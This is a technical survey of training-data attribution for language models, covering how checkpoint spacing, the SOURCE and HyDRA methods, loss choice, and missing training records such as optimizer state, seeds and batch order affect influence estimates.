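Small image classifiers are a poor guide to pretraining, where a thousand updates may separate one checkpoint from the next. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such gaps directly in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models that each have 154 public checkpoints: one before training, ten at updates doubling from 1 to 512, and one every thousand updates from 1,000 to 143,000.

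Their score has no query. It measures how far an example's gradient step moves the model towards its own final parameters, as a reduction in squared distance. If training used plain SGD, the exact score of example $z$ at update $k$ would be

$$2\,\Delta_z^{\top}\left(\theta_T-\frac{\theta_k+\theta_{k+1}}{2}\right),\qquad \Delta_z=-\eta_k\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$$

This is twice the dot product of the example's step with the direction from the middle of the update to the end of training. The checkpoint version computes the example's gradient at the last checkpoint before the update and replaces $\theta_k$ and $\theta_{k+1}$ with the checkpoints on either side.

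Nishida and colleagues reran three stretches of 1,000 updates for the 70-million-parameter model and kept every state. At each update they drew 100 examples from the real batch and computed both scores.

| Updates rerun | Rank correlation | Ordinary (Pearson) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.592 | 0.622 |
| 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.811 | 0.808 |
| 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.947 | 0.950 |

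The same number of steps between checkpoints causes a large error early in training but very little late in training. Nishida and colleagues explain this by the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which shrinks as training goes on. The bound above is consistent with their explanation.

The comparison isolates the effect of checkpoint spacing because the exact and approximate scores are otherwise computed the same way. Pythia's developers trained with Adam, but both scores assume SGD, so the comparison doesn't measure any error from that assumption. Both scores also measure progress towards the final parameters rather than a fall in any query's loss. The correlation of 0.947 therefore doesn't show that the scores predict the model's behaviour or match an example's actual effect under Adam.

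TracInCP probably does worse than these figures at the same checkpoint spacing. It multiplies two gradients that both change between checkpoints, whereas the direction to a distant end point should change only slowly over a thousand updates. Nishida and colleagues also used the known data order to score each example near the point where training used it, which TracInCP doesn't do. They tested only the smallest model, and nothing before update 1,000, when the trajectory may change fastest.

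Their score also depends on its end point. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, using the checkpoint at update 140,000 as the end point left the rankings almost unchanged (mean rank correlation 0.997), but using much earlier checkpoints gave very different rankings.

### When an example stops helping and starts to harm

The one-parameter case went wrong because a training example that helped early did harm later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the same reversal in networks in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They trained a small two-layer linear network to list the features of eight living things. Such a network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones, first separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

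While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, training on the dog helps it learn the sparrow, because they share animal features. Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog makes the sparrow harder to learn. Lee, Smith and colleagues derived this pattern mathematically and checked it by retraining without the dog and comparing the losses throughout the run.

They then removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. Removing it near epoch 3,000 hurt learning of the cat the most, while removing it near epoch 6,000 helped the most. Scores computed from checkpoints at those two points would have opposite signs, though each would be accurate for its own point in training.

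Influence estimates for Pythia models show a similar reversal between opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets. Very early in training, each kind helped the model predict the other, but the relationship turned negative as the model learned to tell them apart. This evidence is weaker because the estimates come from how the losses on different tokens vary together when the parameters move randomly around a checkpoint, and the models were not retrained to confirm the change of sign.

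In *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, Xu and Wu (2025) split runs into early, middle and late stages and estimated each example's effect on the test loss within each stage. They used a form of unrolling, so they had every state in the stages they compared. The table gives Kendall's tau between rankings for a neural network on four datasets.

| Dataset | Early and late | Early and full run | Middle and full run | Late and full run |
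|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| EMNIST (digits and letters) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

On MNIST, an example's influence in the late stage is almost unrelated to its influence in the early stage and only weakly related to its influence over the whole run. The middle stage comes closest to the full run on all four datasets, which fits Pruthi and colleagues' finding that one checkpoint from the middle works better than the last one. However, the differences are often small compared with the variation between seeds. Most examples' influence also doesn't reverse or drift. When Xu and Wu left out 256 examples one at a time for single epochs, 65% to 98% of them, depending on the model and dataset, kept a steady influence relative to the others.

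Scores for different kinds of data also change during training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, Nishida and colleagues found that scientific and technical text was common among the lowest-scoring examples in the first half of training and became more common among the highest-scoring ones later. Literature moved in the opposite direction. When they used TracIn-style scores for particular queries, the pattern depended on the query and the crossover did not consistently appear. So a stage of training that matters for the model's overall path may not matter for the behaviour someone wants to trace.

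Lee, Smith and colleagues warn that contributions with opposite signs can cancel in TracIn-style sums and in SOURCE, a method that models the stretches between checkpoints. A training example that helped a great deal and then did equal harm gets a score near zero, the same as one that had no effect. The researchers concede that the total may still be correct. Cancellation is not an error when the goal is to measure net credit, but the separate terms are more useful than their sum for explaining a particular change in the model.

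Sparse checkpoints may include one side of the reversal and miss the other, in which case the total is also wrong.

### Is it better to ignore the exact order?

Pruthi and colleagues suggest in a footnote, however, that TracInCP is in a sense an improvement on the exact definition, because it ignores the order in which one particular run happened to process the data. That order changes from run to run, so if someone wants an example's average influence across runs, it is noise, and reproducing it does not improve the estimate.

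TracInCP has the advantage of giving identical examples equal scores at any checkpoint, since their gradients are the same. Step-by-step TracIn gives the two copies in the earlier model scores of 8 and 2 only because one came first. If the order were random, each would average 5. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that step-by-step scores for identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude, and conclude that TracInCP is closer to the expected influence. They add that it routinely outperforms step-by-step TracIn on many tasks.

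*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* compares scores from small networks trained on about a thousand handwritten digits and about 800 handwritten letters, with only the order of the data changed between runs.

| | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step TracIn, rank correlation between orders | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TracInCP, rank correlation between orders | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Step-by-step TracIn, overlap of the top tenth | 19% | 22% |
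| TracInCP, overlap of the top tenth | 79% | 70% |

TracInCP is clearly more stable, but a stable method can still be wrong. Representer points had a correlation of 0.93 between orders on the letters, yet failed to pick out examples that the researchers had poisoned there. TracInCP did pick out the poisoned examples on both datasets when the researchers averaged its scores over 20 models, and so did step-by-step TracIn. The paper does not report a direct test of the reply, which would compare TracInCP scores from one run with step-by-step scores averaged over many runs.

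Ignoring the order also does not remove the checkpoint error. With a single checkpoint at the end of the two-copy run, where θ = 3, TracInCP gives each copy 0.5 × (−1) × (−1) = 0.5. The scores are equal, as they should be on average, but they are only a tenth of the right size. With real data, scores shrink by different amounts for different examples, so the ranking can become less accurate too. In *MathaMAGICal*, gradients from a single checkpoint did little better than chance at predicting the effects of retraining.

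The reply fails entirely if developers chose the data order deliberately. Developers of language models often add more mathematics and code towards the end of pretraining. Scoring that added text at early checkpoints credits it with influence at steps where no run of this recipe would have trained on it, and an average over shuffled orders would describe a different recipe. The reply also fails when the aim is to trace one released model's behaviour, because the answer depends partly on where each file actually came in the order.

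So the reply is good for choosing data for a future run with shuffled batches. But it doesn't justify using few checkpoints instead of many, because the average over possible visiting times depends on the whole run.

### Where to save checkpoints

The bound suggests saving checkpoints more often where the parameters or gradients change quickly. If the product of the distance travelled per update, the learning rate and the rate at which gradients change is 100 times larger in one stage than in another, the bound for a fixed number of checkpoints is smallest when they are ten times closer together in the first stage than in the second. In the one-parameter example, moving the four checkpoints from updates 5, 10, 15 and 20 to updates 2, 5, 10 and 20 changes the score from −0.053 to −0.006. The step-by-step score is 0.079, so this removes about a third of the checkpoint error without extra storage.

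When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, their terms in the sum need to be weighted. The TracInCP formula counts each checkpoint once, however many updates it represents. Pythia's public record has eleven checkpoints up to update 512, which would make up 7% of the terms in an unweighted sum but cover less than half a percent of the training. Multiplying each term by the number of updates it represents corrects this, and using the sum of the logged learning rates over those updates is better still.

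Pruthi and colleagues advise saving checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, more often where it falls faster, and skipping the unsettled beginning and flat end of training. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) follows this advice with three checkpoints, taken after large falls in validation loss. With so few, skipping the beginning is reasonable because one early checkpoint represents the steps around it poorly, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in that period. A developer with more storage should instead save densely at the beginning, since a gap of a thousand updates caused the most error early in Pythia's training.

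The overall loss can also be a poor guide for a particular query, because it may barely move while the model gains or loses one ability. Saving checkpoints only when the loss falls will miss the periods when the query's loss rises, which are the ones that matter to someone tracing a harmful behaviour. It is safer to track the losses on a varied set of test questions during training and save a checkpoint when any of them changes quickly in either direction. It also helps to save when the data mixture or learning rate changes, since the assumptions behind TracInCP are least likely to hold across those changes.

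Some uses need only a few checkpoints. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) chose training subsets for image classifiers using between 1 and 20 checkpoints and found no consistent difference in the resulting models' accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on half of CIFAR-100 reached 61.8% accuracy when the subset was chosen with one checkpoint and 61.9% with twenty. For finding wrong labels, late checkpoints can work best. Xu and Wu flipped 25 labels in a set of handwritten ones and sevens. Using a convolutional network's last epoch, they found 23.6 of the flipped labels on average, compared with 18.4 using the first epoch and 21.8 using the whole run.

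Other kinds of error are more sensitive to checkpoint spacing. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) looks for annotation errors in videos by tracking each frame's loss across checkpoints, without using gradients. On surgical videos, its detection score (the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance) was 92.0 with every checkpoint, 89.1 with every second one and 85.7 with every tenth. Wrong labels often affected the loss over long stretches of training and could still be detected fairly well with fewer checkpoints, while detecting errors in the order of events could depend on particular checkpoints.

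If a training run is deterministic, the developer can wait until it ends to choose which checkpoints to save. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) did this by training each network once without saving any checkpoints. Every 100 updates, the program logged the losses, the accuracies, the size of the parameters and a hash, a short code that changes if any parameter does. The researchers chose checkpoints by applying a fixed rule to these logs, then trained again from the same seed and saved only those states. At each chosen update, the program compared the new hash with the logged one and stopped if they differed. Training twice is easy with a small network but impractical with a large one. A large developer can get most of the benefit by saving resumable checkpoints at moderate intervals and rerunning only the stretches where the logged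 losses show that something changed.

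## Can modelling the steps between checkpoints reduce the error?

An example can lower the query's loss at the update that used it and still have no effect on the final model, because later training may undo the change. TracInCP takes the dot product of the example's and the query's gradients at each checkpoint and sums the results as if every change lasted. Unrolling tracks each change through later training by multiplying it by $I - \eta_k H_k$ for every later update $k$, but computing each factor requires the parameters at that update.

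Bae and colleagues developed SOURCE, a method that estimates the product of these factors from a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments, assumes the average gradient and curvature stay constant within each one, and replaces the long product with one formula per segment.

### From many updates to one formula

Suppose segment $\ell$ contains $K_\ell$ updates. SOURCE averages the learning rate, the training example's gradient and the Hessian over the segment. The average learning rate, $\bar\eta_\ell$, comes from the log. The average gradient, $\bar g_\ell$, and the average Hessian, $\bar H_\ell$, come from the segment's checkpoints.

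If every update in the segment has the same factor, a change that was there at the start gets multiplied by that factor $K_\ell$ times. For small steps, this power is close to a matrix exponential:

$$S_\ell = \exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell) \approx (I - \bar\eta_\ell \bar H_\ell)^{K_\ell}$$

In a direction with curvature σ, the change keeps a fraction $e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}$ of its size.

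The segment also adds new changes whenever a batch includes the example. With N training examples and random batches of B, the example appears B/N times per update on average, and each appearance contributes $\bar\eta_\ell/B$ times its gradient. Leaving it out therefore shifts the parameters by $\bar\eta_\ell\,\bar g_\ell/N$ per update on average. Shifts from early in the segment have more time to fade than late ones, and adding them all up gives

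$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\left(I - \exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell)\right)\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell$$

The last step carries each segment's contribution through the segments after it and multiplies the sum by the query's gradient at the final parameters. With three segments, the predicted rise in the query's loss when the example is absent is

$$\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\left(S_3 S_2\, r_1 + S_3\, r_2 + r_3\right)$$

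The table shows this calculation for an example that appears only in the first of two training segments. Each segment has 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, and the table gives sizes in multiples of $\bar g/N$.

| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total shift if nothing faded | 10 | 10 |
| Shift left at the end of the first segment | 1.00 | 9.95 |
| Fraction that survives the second segment | 0.00005 | 0.990 |
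| Shift left at the end of training | 0.00005 | 9.85 |

Later training erases almost all of the example's effect in the high-curvature direction but very little of it in the low-curvature direction. TracInCP treats the two directions alike, so it can give a high score to an example whose effect has vanished.

Influence functions are wrong here for a different reason. They divide the gradient by the curvature, which gives a shift of 1 in the first direction and 1,000 in the second. But when the curvature isn't negative, 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.1 can shift the parameters by at most 10 in these units. Training would produce the shift of 1,000 only if it continued until it converged. For a single segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function that divides by $\sigma + 1/(\bar\eta K)$ instead of $\sigma$. Users of influence functions often add a constant of this kind, called damping,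 and tune it by hand. Bae and colleagues derive it from the learning rate and the number of updates.

### What SOURCE needs and what it averages away

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in most of their experiments and grouped them into three equal segments for the early, middle and late parts of training. SOURCE also needs the training data, the learning rates and the number of updates in each segment.

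The formula also depends on how the optimizer scales each step. For SGD with momentum of 0.9, Bae and colleagues multiply the learning rate by ten, because each gradient eventually moves the parameters ten times as far as it would without momentum. For Adam, they multiply the gradients and the curvature by the optimizer's scaling of each parameter, which they also treat as constant within a segment. A checkpoint that saves only the parameters doesn't contain that scaling. The formula also has no term for how an example changes the scaling itself, and in the earlier one-parameter Adam run, the example affected the model only through that change.

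SOURCE does not need the batch order, or even a record of which update used the example. It therefore estimates an example's average effect across a segment and can't recover the effect of using it at a particular update. In the high-curvature direction above, a shift from the last of the 100 updates is still at full size at the end of the segment, but only 0.003% of a shift from the first update remains. SOURCE assigns every position the average, about 10%. In the low-curvature direction, position hardly matters because at least 99% of a shift from any update remains.

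That is enough for choosing data for a new, shuffled run. To trace one released model, someone with the batch order could put the true number of remaining updates into the exponential. The published method doesn't do this, and the gradient and curvature would still be averages if it did.

### How steady does training have to be?

The formula for $r_\ell$ assumes that the average gradient and curvature stay constant throughout a segment. In the previous section's one-parameter run of 20 updates, the curvature stays at 1, but the gradient falls from 1 to about 0.14. Exact unrolling gives a shift of 0.270 in the final θ for removing the one training example.

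| Segments | Shift, averaging the gradient over every state | Shift, using one checkpoint at the end of each segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.295 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.276 | 0.199 |

With a single segment, SOURCE overestimates the shift by 41% even when the average gradient is exactly right. The average spreads the large early gradients over the whole segment, so the estimate places too much of their effect late in the segment. Four segments reduce this error to 2%, but more segments help only if the checkpoints in them are representative. In the last column, the gradient at the end of each segment is smaller than the segment's average, so even four segments recover only about three quarters of the shift.

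SOURCE also treats the gradients and curvature at different updates as statistically independent. Random batches vary independently, but the parameters barely change from one update to the next, so a run that enters a flat region tends to stay there. Suppose the curvature in some direction is 0 throughout a segment in half of all runs and 0.2 in the other half, with $\bar\eta K = 10$. A parameter change in that direction survives in full in the flat runs and shrinks to 14% in the others, so 57% survives on average. SOURCE uses the average curvature of 0.1 and gets 37%.

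Bae and colleagues compute the curvature with EK-FAC, which approximates a version of the Hessian that has no negative curvature for the usual losses. This keeps the exponential from growing without limit, but it also means SOURCE can only preserve or shrink an effect. SOURCE would give finite scores for the long run in *MathaMAGICal*, where MAGIC's calculation overflowed, but only because it would leave out the growth that caused the overflow.

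Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large language model is pretraining. They suggest using more segments, which requires more computation, and leave choosing the segment boundaries automatically to future work.

### Keeping every step but dropping the curvature

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, made the opposite trade. Their method, HyDRA, follows every update, but its fast version sets the Hessian of the training examples' loss to zero. Under SGD with weight decay λ, the effect of removing example $z$ then follows

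$$d_{k+1} = (1-\eta_k\lambda)\,d_k + \frac{\eta_k}{B}\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$$

where the last term is present only if batch $k$ contains $z$. Weight decay is the only thing that makes an effect fade. In one experiment, dropping the Hessian made the calculation 971 times faster.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error for plain gradient descent, assuming that training converges and that the true effects stay below some limit $M$. If the curvature is at most $\beta$, the error after $t$ updates is less than $\beta M \eta_1/(\eta_t\lambda)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at update $t$ and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. This guarantee is weak, because with a constant learning rate, a curvature limit of 1 and a weight decay of 0.001, it allows an error 1,000 times as large as $M$.

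Their experiments were more favourable. The fast scores correlated highly with scores that kept the Hessian, and were closer to them than influence functions were. But this shows agreement between two calculations, which is an easier test than comparing the scores with the results of retraining.

### What retraining shows

Bae and colleagues ran that test on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They trained a three-layer network on about 6,000 of its images and computed the LDS with random halves of the training data. For the last column, they averaged each method's scores over ten training runs, except for TRAK, which combines models in its own way.

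| Method | States used from each run | LDS, one run | LDS, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 6 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 6 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracInCP | 6 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HyDRA | All, about 1,900 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 1 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

HyDRA had about 300 times as many states as SOURCE but scored about a third as high. Influence functions, which used only the final state and its curvature, also scored higher than HyDRA. Bae and colleagues left out HyDRA's weight-decay term, which at their settings would have shrunk an effect by about 0.03% per update, or roughly 40% over a whole run. But weight decay shrinks an effect equally in every direction, so it can't replace the curvature. At least for this network, then, a rough estimate of how later updates alter a change is more useful than an exact record of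 where the change began.

SOURCE uses the example gradients and curvature at every checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much compute as influence functions at the final one. A second version averages the parameters within each segment and computes the gradients and curvature once per segment, which halves the compute for a small loss of accuracy. Even the full version seems worth the extra compute here, because its score from one run matched that of influence functions averaged over ten runs.

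With a single run per method, SOURCE also had the highest LDS on all of Bae and colleagues' other tasks, which included regression, classifying text with BERT and fine-tuning GPT-2. With ten runs, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. Three segments usually worked better than one, although one was often good enough to be useful. No method accurately predicted the effect of removing a single example, probably because of retraining noise.

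SOURCE's advantage over influence functions should be largest where the assumptions behind influence functions are plainly false. To test this, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values and stopped training after three epochs, well before convergence. Influence functions did worse than TracInCP, and SOURCE did better than both. In a related test with linear models, the gap between SOURCE and influence functions narrowed as training went on, as the theory predicts.

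The second experiment trained a model on one dataset and then on another, and attributed its behaviour on the second kind of data to examples from the first. For instance, a network learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then digits rotated by 30 degrees. Each stage was a segment, so the estimate was $S_2 r_1$, the first stage's contribution reduced by whatever the second stage erased. Influence functions can't separate the stages, so Bae and colleagues gave them the combined data. In most of these tests, SOURCE from a single run beat the other methods even when they averaged over ten runs. The setup resembles language model training, where fine-tuning may hide the effects of pretraining data, but the networks here were small image classifiers and the first stage lasted 20 or 30 epochs.

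SOURCE is still much less accurate than exact unrolling where exact unrolling works. In the GPT-2 comparison by Quirke and colleagues, SOURCE came second to MAGIC, with an LDS of 0.387 against 0.983. Influence functions scored 0.257, so modelling the segments closed less than a fifth of the gap between influence functions and MAGIC. Part of the remaining gap is probably there because SOURCE averages over data orders.

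### Finding the source of an invented fact

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested checkpoint methods on a larger language model, Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters and was fine-tuned with LoRA. The paper's benchmark, CATT, consists of invented facts, so the model can only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents. In one task, the documents describe made-up functions that always return the same made-up token. A harder version adds distractors, one-line documents in the same format as the test question but about a different function. In the other task, the documents give rules for sorting objects into two queues, for example by whether a suitcase has a red strap.

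Most runs took about 1,000 updates, or 2,000 with distractors. TracIn and SOURCE used eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each of two seeds. The measure was recall. If N documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them among the N highest-scoring documents. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.01 or 0.02.

The choice of loss for the training documents made a large difference. Training minimised cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. The alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). For each token, the two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p times as large, so at p = 0.99 it is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. Once a model has learned a fact well, cross-entropy therefore gives little weight to the words that state it.

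| Task | TracIn, cross-entropy | SOURCE, cross-entropy | TracIn, log-odds | SOURCE, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Sorting rules | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Changing the loss raised recall on the plain function task from about 0.2 to 1, while replacing TracIn with SOURCE made almost no difference. Under cross-entropy, checkpoints helped somewhat, since the same dot product of gradients had a recall of 0.07 when computed at the final model alone. The earlier checkpoints may help because they date from before the model predicted the facts with high confidence.

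Both methods failed on the distractors even with the better loss, because the distractors were much shorter than the real documents. Each score is an average over a document's tokens. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so in a real document many irrelevant tokens dilute the few that matter. Yu and colleagues tried other ways of combining token scores in a version of TracIn with compressed gradients. With log-odds, averaging over all tokens gave a recall of 0.07, summing them gave 0.93, and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens gave 0.99. They didn't compute token scores for SOURCE, so it is unknown whether the same correction would work for it.

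The near-tie between TracIn and SOURCE is weak evidence against modelling the steps, because Yu and colleagues ran a reduced form of SOURCE. They treated each checkpoint as its own segment and used the curvature to shrink changes within it, but they left out the factors that carry a change through later segments. They also took the query's gradient at each checkpoint instead of at the end of training. In the two-direction example, this version would give the high-curvature direction a shift of 1.00, although almost none of the change survives to the end of training. Their version is closer to TracIn with a curvature correction than to the method Bae and colleagues tested.

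Recall also measures something different from the LDS. BM25, a plain keyword search, had a recall of at least 0.96 on all three tasks without using the model. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model on real facts. Removing all 11,522 examples that stated any of 50 facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 9 percentage points, while removing the same number of examples chosen by influence functions, with log-odds and the ten highest-scoring tokens, lowered it by 46 points. The documents that state a fact are therefore often not the ones whose removal lowers accuracy most. The experiment didn't include TracIn or SOURCE, so it doesn't show whether log-odds would also improve their predictions about retraining. The derivation of SOURCE gives no reason to expect an improvement, since the actual training steps followed the cross-entropy gradient.

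## What can still be attributed when parts of the record are missing?

TracInCP and SOURCE work without the states between checkpoints, but they need the training examples, the learning rates and checkpoints from each stage of training. Real records often lack one or more of these. Some missing items can be recomputed from the rest, but losing others makes some kinds of questions impossible to answer.

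| Missing item | What fails | What might restore it | What one can still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer state | Exact replay from that checkpoint, and AdamW-influence | Replay from an earlier resumable checkpoint | How an SGD formula would score the examples |
| Learning rates | The weight of each update, and the rate at which effects fade | The schedule's formula, from the code or a technical report | Which examples scored highest within a short stretch |
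| Batch order | Replay, and any score for one particular use of an example | The seed, the data-loading code and the number of processors | The average effect over shuffled orders |
| Random seeds | Replay of shuffling, augmentation and dropout | A search through likely seeds | The average effect over seeds |
| Restarts and skipped batches | The match between batches and updates | Replay between checkpoints under each possible history | Effects within uninterrupted stretches |
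| An earlier training stage | Tracing anything to that stage's examples through the run | Another copy of its checkpoints and log | Effects of the later stages |
| Text of the examples | Every gradient, and so every method in this table | A copy of the dataset | What kind of data would have had a similar effect |

### Optimizer state

Developers have a good reason to drop the optimizer state, since it takes up most of a checkpoint. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that a checkpoint that can resume training is at least seven times the size of the model stored in 16-bit numbers. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes importing a checkpoint without AdamW's averages as a common workflow.

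Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, measured how this affects training by fine-tuning a small GPT-2-style model with AdamW for 1,500 updates and interrupting it repeatedly. When each restart restored the full optimizer state, the final perplexity was 24.863, exactly as it was without interruptions. When pauses were short and frequent and the averages were empty after each one, perplexity rose to 25.609. Keeping a shrunken copy of the first average recovered about 21% of the difference, but one of the five seeds did worse than with empty averages.

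Someone who only wants to continue training might accept that rise. For attribution, however, the rerun has left the original path, so its later states are not the ones that produced the released model. Perplexity doesn't show how much any example's score has changed. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) proposes a more direct test. A developer copies a complete training state, resets the averages in one copy, and trains both on the same batches for one or two half-lives of the average. The difference between their outputs, measured after those batches and again at the end of training, is the effect of the reset. A developer with a few complete checkpoints could use this test to judge how much the missing averages matter at the incomplete ones.

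The log also contains most of what one needs to estimate Adam's two running averages. At Adam's default settings, the last 44 batches make up 99% of the first average and the last 4,600 make up 99% of the second. Many language models are trained with a decay rate of 0.95 instead of 0.999 for the second average, which reduces the 4,600 batches to 90. One can run those batches through the saved model and average the gradients. The result is approximate because the parameters were changing while the original averages built up. Mitra's results with a different partial repair were uneven, which is a reason to test this one before relying on it.

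If the original run restarted with its averages at zero, nothing is missing at that point, and a replay can also start from zero there, provided the log records the reset. Otherwise, the fallback is the SGD formula, which did much worse than the AdamW formula in tests by Deng and colleagues.

### Learning rates and random seeds

If every learning rate is wrong by the same factor, TracIn's ranking doesn't change, because every score is wrong by that factor too. Nishida and colleagues ranked examples within only one checkpoint interval at a time, so they left the learning rate out of their TracIn-style scores. Across a whole run, changes in the rate matter. If the rate fell to a tenth of its peak but someone assumes it stayed constant, the last examples get ten times too much credit compared with those at the peak.

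Unrolling is far more sensitive to the learning rate. In a direction with curvature 1, a change shrinks to 0.003% of its original size after 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.1. At a rate of 0.05, it shrinks to 0.6%, which is about 220 times as large.

Learning rates usually follow a formula, such as a short rise and a slow decline, so the peak, the length of the rise and the total number of updates are enough to recompute the rate at every update. Pauses in training can make the actual rates differ from the formula, because some programs advance the schedule by clock time and the rate keeps falling while training is stopped. In Mitra's image-classifier tests, this mistake lowered the final accuracy from 87.3% to 87.0%. That drop is within the ordinary variation between seeds, so a good final result is not evidence that the schedule ran as planned.

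A lost seed may be recoverable if the log gives the loss at each update, because seeds are often small whole numbers such as 0 or 42. One can rerun a few updates with each candidate seed and keep the one whose losses match the log. On the same type of chip, the right seed should give nearly the same losses even if rounding differences prevent an exact replay. If the search fails, training with new seeds can still measure an example's average effect, but not its effect on the original model.

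### The order of the data

Without the batch order, nobody can tell which update used an example or how many updates came after it. SOURCE can still be used because it estimates the average over possible orders, but how much accuracy this loses depends on how much the order mattered.

The order of the training data can matter a great deal in small fine-tuning runs. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) covers 100 translation models, fine-tuned on ten subsets of the data with ten shuffles of each, and reports that shuffling alone caused a large variance in performance. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a model trained on shuffled pretraining text did worse than one trained on the same text in a planned order. An average over shuffled orders would therefore describe a weaker model than the one trained in the planned order.

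*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* gives some indication of how much a model's individual character depends on the order of its training data. When a Pythia model trained on the outputs of an identical copy, the probability of a trait rose by 0.32 more than when the two models shared starting parameters but not data order. The rise was smaller by a further 0.026 when they shared data order but not starting parameters. Sharing only one of the two preserved little of the transfer seen between identical models.

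Someone who has lost the data order can still say something about the influence of broad kinds of data, but much less about single files. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models trained on text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic measures. All the models went through the same sequence of learning phases, and the differences in training stability were smaller in larger models. Nishida and colleagues found that changing the data order preserved the main trends in which subject areas scored high or low, although it had somewhat more effect than changing the starting parameters.

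Sometimes missing records rule out a run altogether. Nishida and colleagues also analysed PolyPythias, a set of Pythia models retrained with different seeds. They left out one seed because the released data lacked the indices that show when each text was used in training.

### Interruptions and lost stages

If a run crashes at update 10,400 and resumes from a checkpoint at update 10,000, a log that simply lists the batches will include 400 updates whose effects were lost. If the data loader also went back, the same 400 batches appear twice, and a method that relies on the log counts them twice. If the loader carried on, the method attributes influence to 400 batches that had no effect on the final model. In both cases, it also matches every later batch with the wrong update. Batches the developer skipped, for instance after a sudden rise in the loss, cause the same errors if the log gives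 only the planned order.

If resumable checkpoints were saved before and after an interruption in training, one can replay each possible history from the first checkpoint and keep the one that ends at the second. Otherwise, it is safer to limit attribution to uninterrupted stretches of training.

Files that mix records from two training runs are easy to miss. While testing attribution in reinforcement learning, Nautiyal (*Which Rollout Taught It That?*, 2026) found a run that had silently continued an earlier, interrupted attempt. Its files contained checkpoints and records of the responsible examples from both runs, yet it passed a simple check that training had taken place. Nautiyal discovered the problem by also checking whether old checkpoints existed at the start and whether the number of examples matched the number of steps times the examples per step, and then excluded the run.

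If the record of an early stage is missing, unrolling still works for everything after it, because the formula for an update's effect uses nothing from before that update. If the first checkpoint in the surviving record already shows the behaviour, earlier data were enough to produce it, and attribution to the later stages can only explain how it changed.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) offers an end-point method for tracing a fine-tuned model's behaviour to its pretraining data. The method needs the pretrained parameters as well as the fine-tuned ones, but no trajectory. It treats fine-tuning as if it had included a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters, which links the two models mathematically. The actual fine-tuning had no such penalty, so the link is an assumption,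 and it becomes less plausible the more fine-tuning changed the model.

### Examples without their text

None of these methods can score a training example whose text is missing, because they need the text to compute its gradient. In their study of limited access, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attributor has all the training data. They argue that without all of it, the task is closer to membership inference, which means determining whether a given text was in the training set.

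The model's weights still contain some information about the missing text. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a base model and its fine-tuned version to search public documents for substitutes for the missing text. They choose documents whose gradients add up to a step from the base model towards the fine-tuned one, which they also use to label the documents. They have no checkpoints in between, so they make artificial ones by taking points on the straight line between the two models' weights.

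A model trained on 1,000 documents chosen this way classified news articles with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random documents and 88% for the real training data. But the chosen documents were Wikipedia passages, and they resembled the real data only slightly more than random passages did (85% vocabulary overlap versus 82%). The method looks for data that would have had a similar effect, so even complete success would not identify the documents the developer used.

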